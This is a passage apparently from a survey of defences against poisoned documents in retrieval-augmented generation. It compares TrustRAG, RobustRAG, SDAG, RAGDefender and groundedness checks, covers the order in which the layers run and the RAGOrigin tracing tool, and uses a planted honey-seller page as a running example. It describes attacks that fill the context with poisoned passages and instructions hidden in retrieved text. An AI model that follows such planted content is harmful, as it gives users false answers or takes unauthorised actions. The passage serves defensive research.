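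TrustRAG's effect on correctness is unknown, because the judge couldn't reach a clear verdict on most of its answers. Those answers had a median length of about 170 words and often compared several pieces of evidence. The judge was also less reliable on correctness than on endorsement. On correctness, it agreed with a person in 50 of the 68 cases where both gave a clear verdict.

Zhou and colleagues reported that TrustRAG improved Llama's accuracy on clean Natural Questions from 71% to 82%. The two results could both be right if a long response includes the correct answer somewhere but reaches no clear conclusion. A parent may find such a response hard to use.

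### Which combinations researchers have tested

Dahal and Xiong did not include a groundedness check among their defences. The next table lists the other defences that researchers have tested on poisoned documents in combination with a groundedness check.

| Layer | Tested with a groundedness check? |
|---|---|
| Filtering by document origin | Yes, in He's thesis |
| Detecting signs of poison, including instructions | Yes, in the Trust Index |
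| AuditKIT's freshness and access checks | No, although the same library can score faithfulness |
| RobustRAG, TrustRAG and SDAG | No, each tested without one |
| Per-source check that counts supporting passages | No, only a proposal |

He also proposes checking each claim against the passage the answer cites, with a fallback tuned on clean questions. The system would then probably withhold fewer good answers. It still wouldn't stop an answer that cites the honey seller's page, so it would also have to count how many independent sources agree.

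Adding a second defence doesn't always help. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage in five, a system using SDAG alone gave the attacker's answer 41% of the time and the correct answer 23% of the time. When Dekel and colleagues added RAGDefender, the attacker's answer rose to 50% and the correct answer fell to 15%. RAGDefender may have removed clean passages and left the planted one.

In other cases, one layer is redundant. Kumar and colleagues trained a retriever to rank false passages lower and added a filter that removes documents according to their effect on the answer. On Natural Questions with 10% poisoning, retriever training alone left an attack success rate of 7.2%. The filter alone reduced the rate to zero, so adding the training could not lower it further, although the training did help keep the passage ranking accurate. They haven't yet tested the system against *PoisonedRAG* and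 call doing so their most important next step.

He concludes that researchers should test defence layers in every combination, because each layer's effect depends on which others are running. Three layers require eight tests, since each layer can be on or off. Without these tests, an operator can't tell whether the groundedness check contributes anything or only adds refusals.

### Why the order matters

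Retrieved text has to be screened for instructions before it reaches the answering model, especially if the model can send emails or run commands, because a check on the final answer comes too late to stop those actions.

The model and the groundedness check also have to receive the same filtered passages. Suppose the filter removes the honey seller's page, and the model answers "twelve months" from memory. If the check still uses the retriever's original list, it will find "six months" there and reject the true answer. A correction feature such as Microsoft's could then change the answer to "six months", restoring the false claim that the filter had removed.

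If the filter removes every passage, the check has nothing to compare the answer with. A check that requires support would reject any factual answer, while DeepEval's default would pass any answer. The operator needs a separate rule for this case, such as one that makes the system decline to answer or label the answer as coming from the model's own knowledge.

TrustRAG is particularly hard to combine with a groundedness check. When planted passages fill the context, TrustRAG's correct answers come from the model's memory, so the check would reject them. The developer could add the model's own notes to the grounding source, but the check would then be comparing the model's answer with text from the same model.

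Checking each separate answer for groundedness before RobustRAG's vote makes little sense, because "six months" is fully grounded in the honey seller's page and would pass and keep its vote. After the vote, a per-source check could count the passages that support the winning answer, and the system could show that number to the user.

Putting the layers in the right order doesn't help if they all fail under the same conditions. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but many of these defences depend on clean passages being in the majority. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) screens documents when they enter the collection, after retrieval and during generation. Its retrieval and generation layers recover the correct answer only while planted passages are a minority of those retrieved, so an attacker who fills the context with planted passages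 defeats both. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection, found that attackers routinely defeat apparently successful defences by adapting to them.

Some attacks will get through, so an operator needs a way to find the responsible passages afterwards. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tool for this purpose. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It works down the retriever's ranking in batches, running the system on each batch to see whether the wrong answer comes back, and stops once enough batches produce a different answer. It then scores each passage in those batches by how closely it matches the question in embedding and in meaning, and by how much it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Finally, it separates out the high-scoring passages so that the operator can delete them from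 the collection.

RAGOrigin can't start until someone reports the error, and a parent who sees "six months" next to a "verified" badge has little reason to report it.
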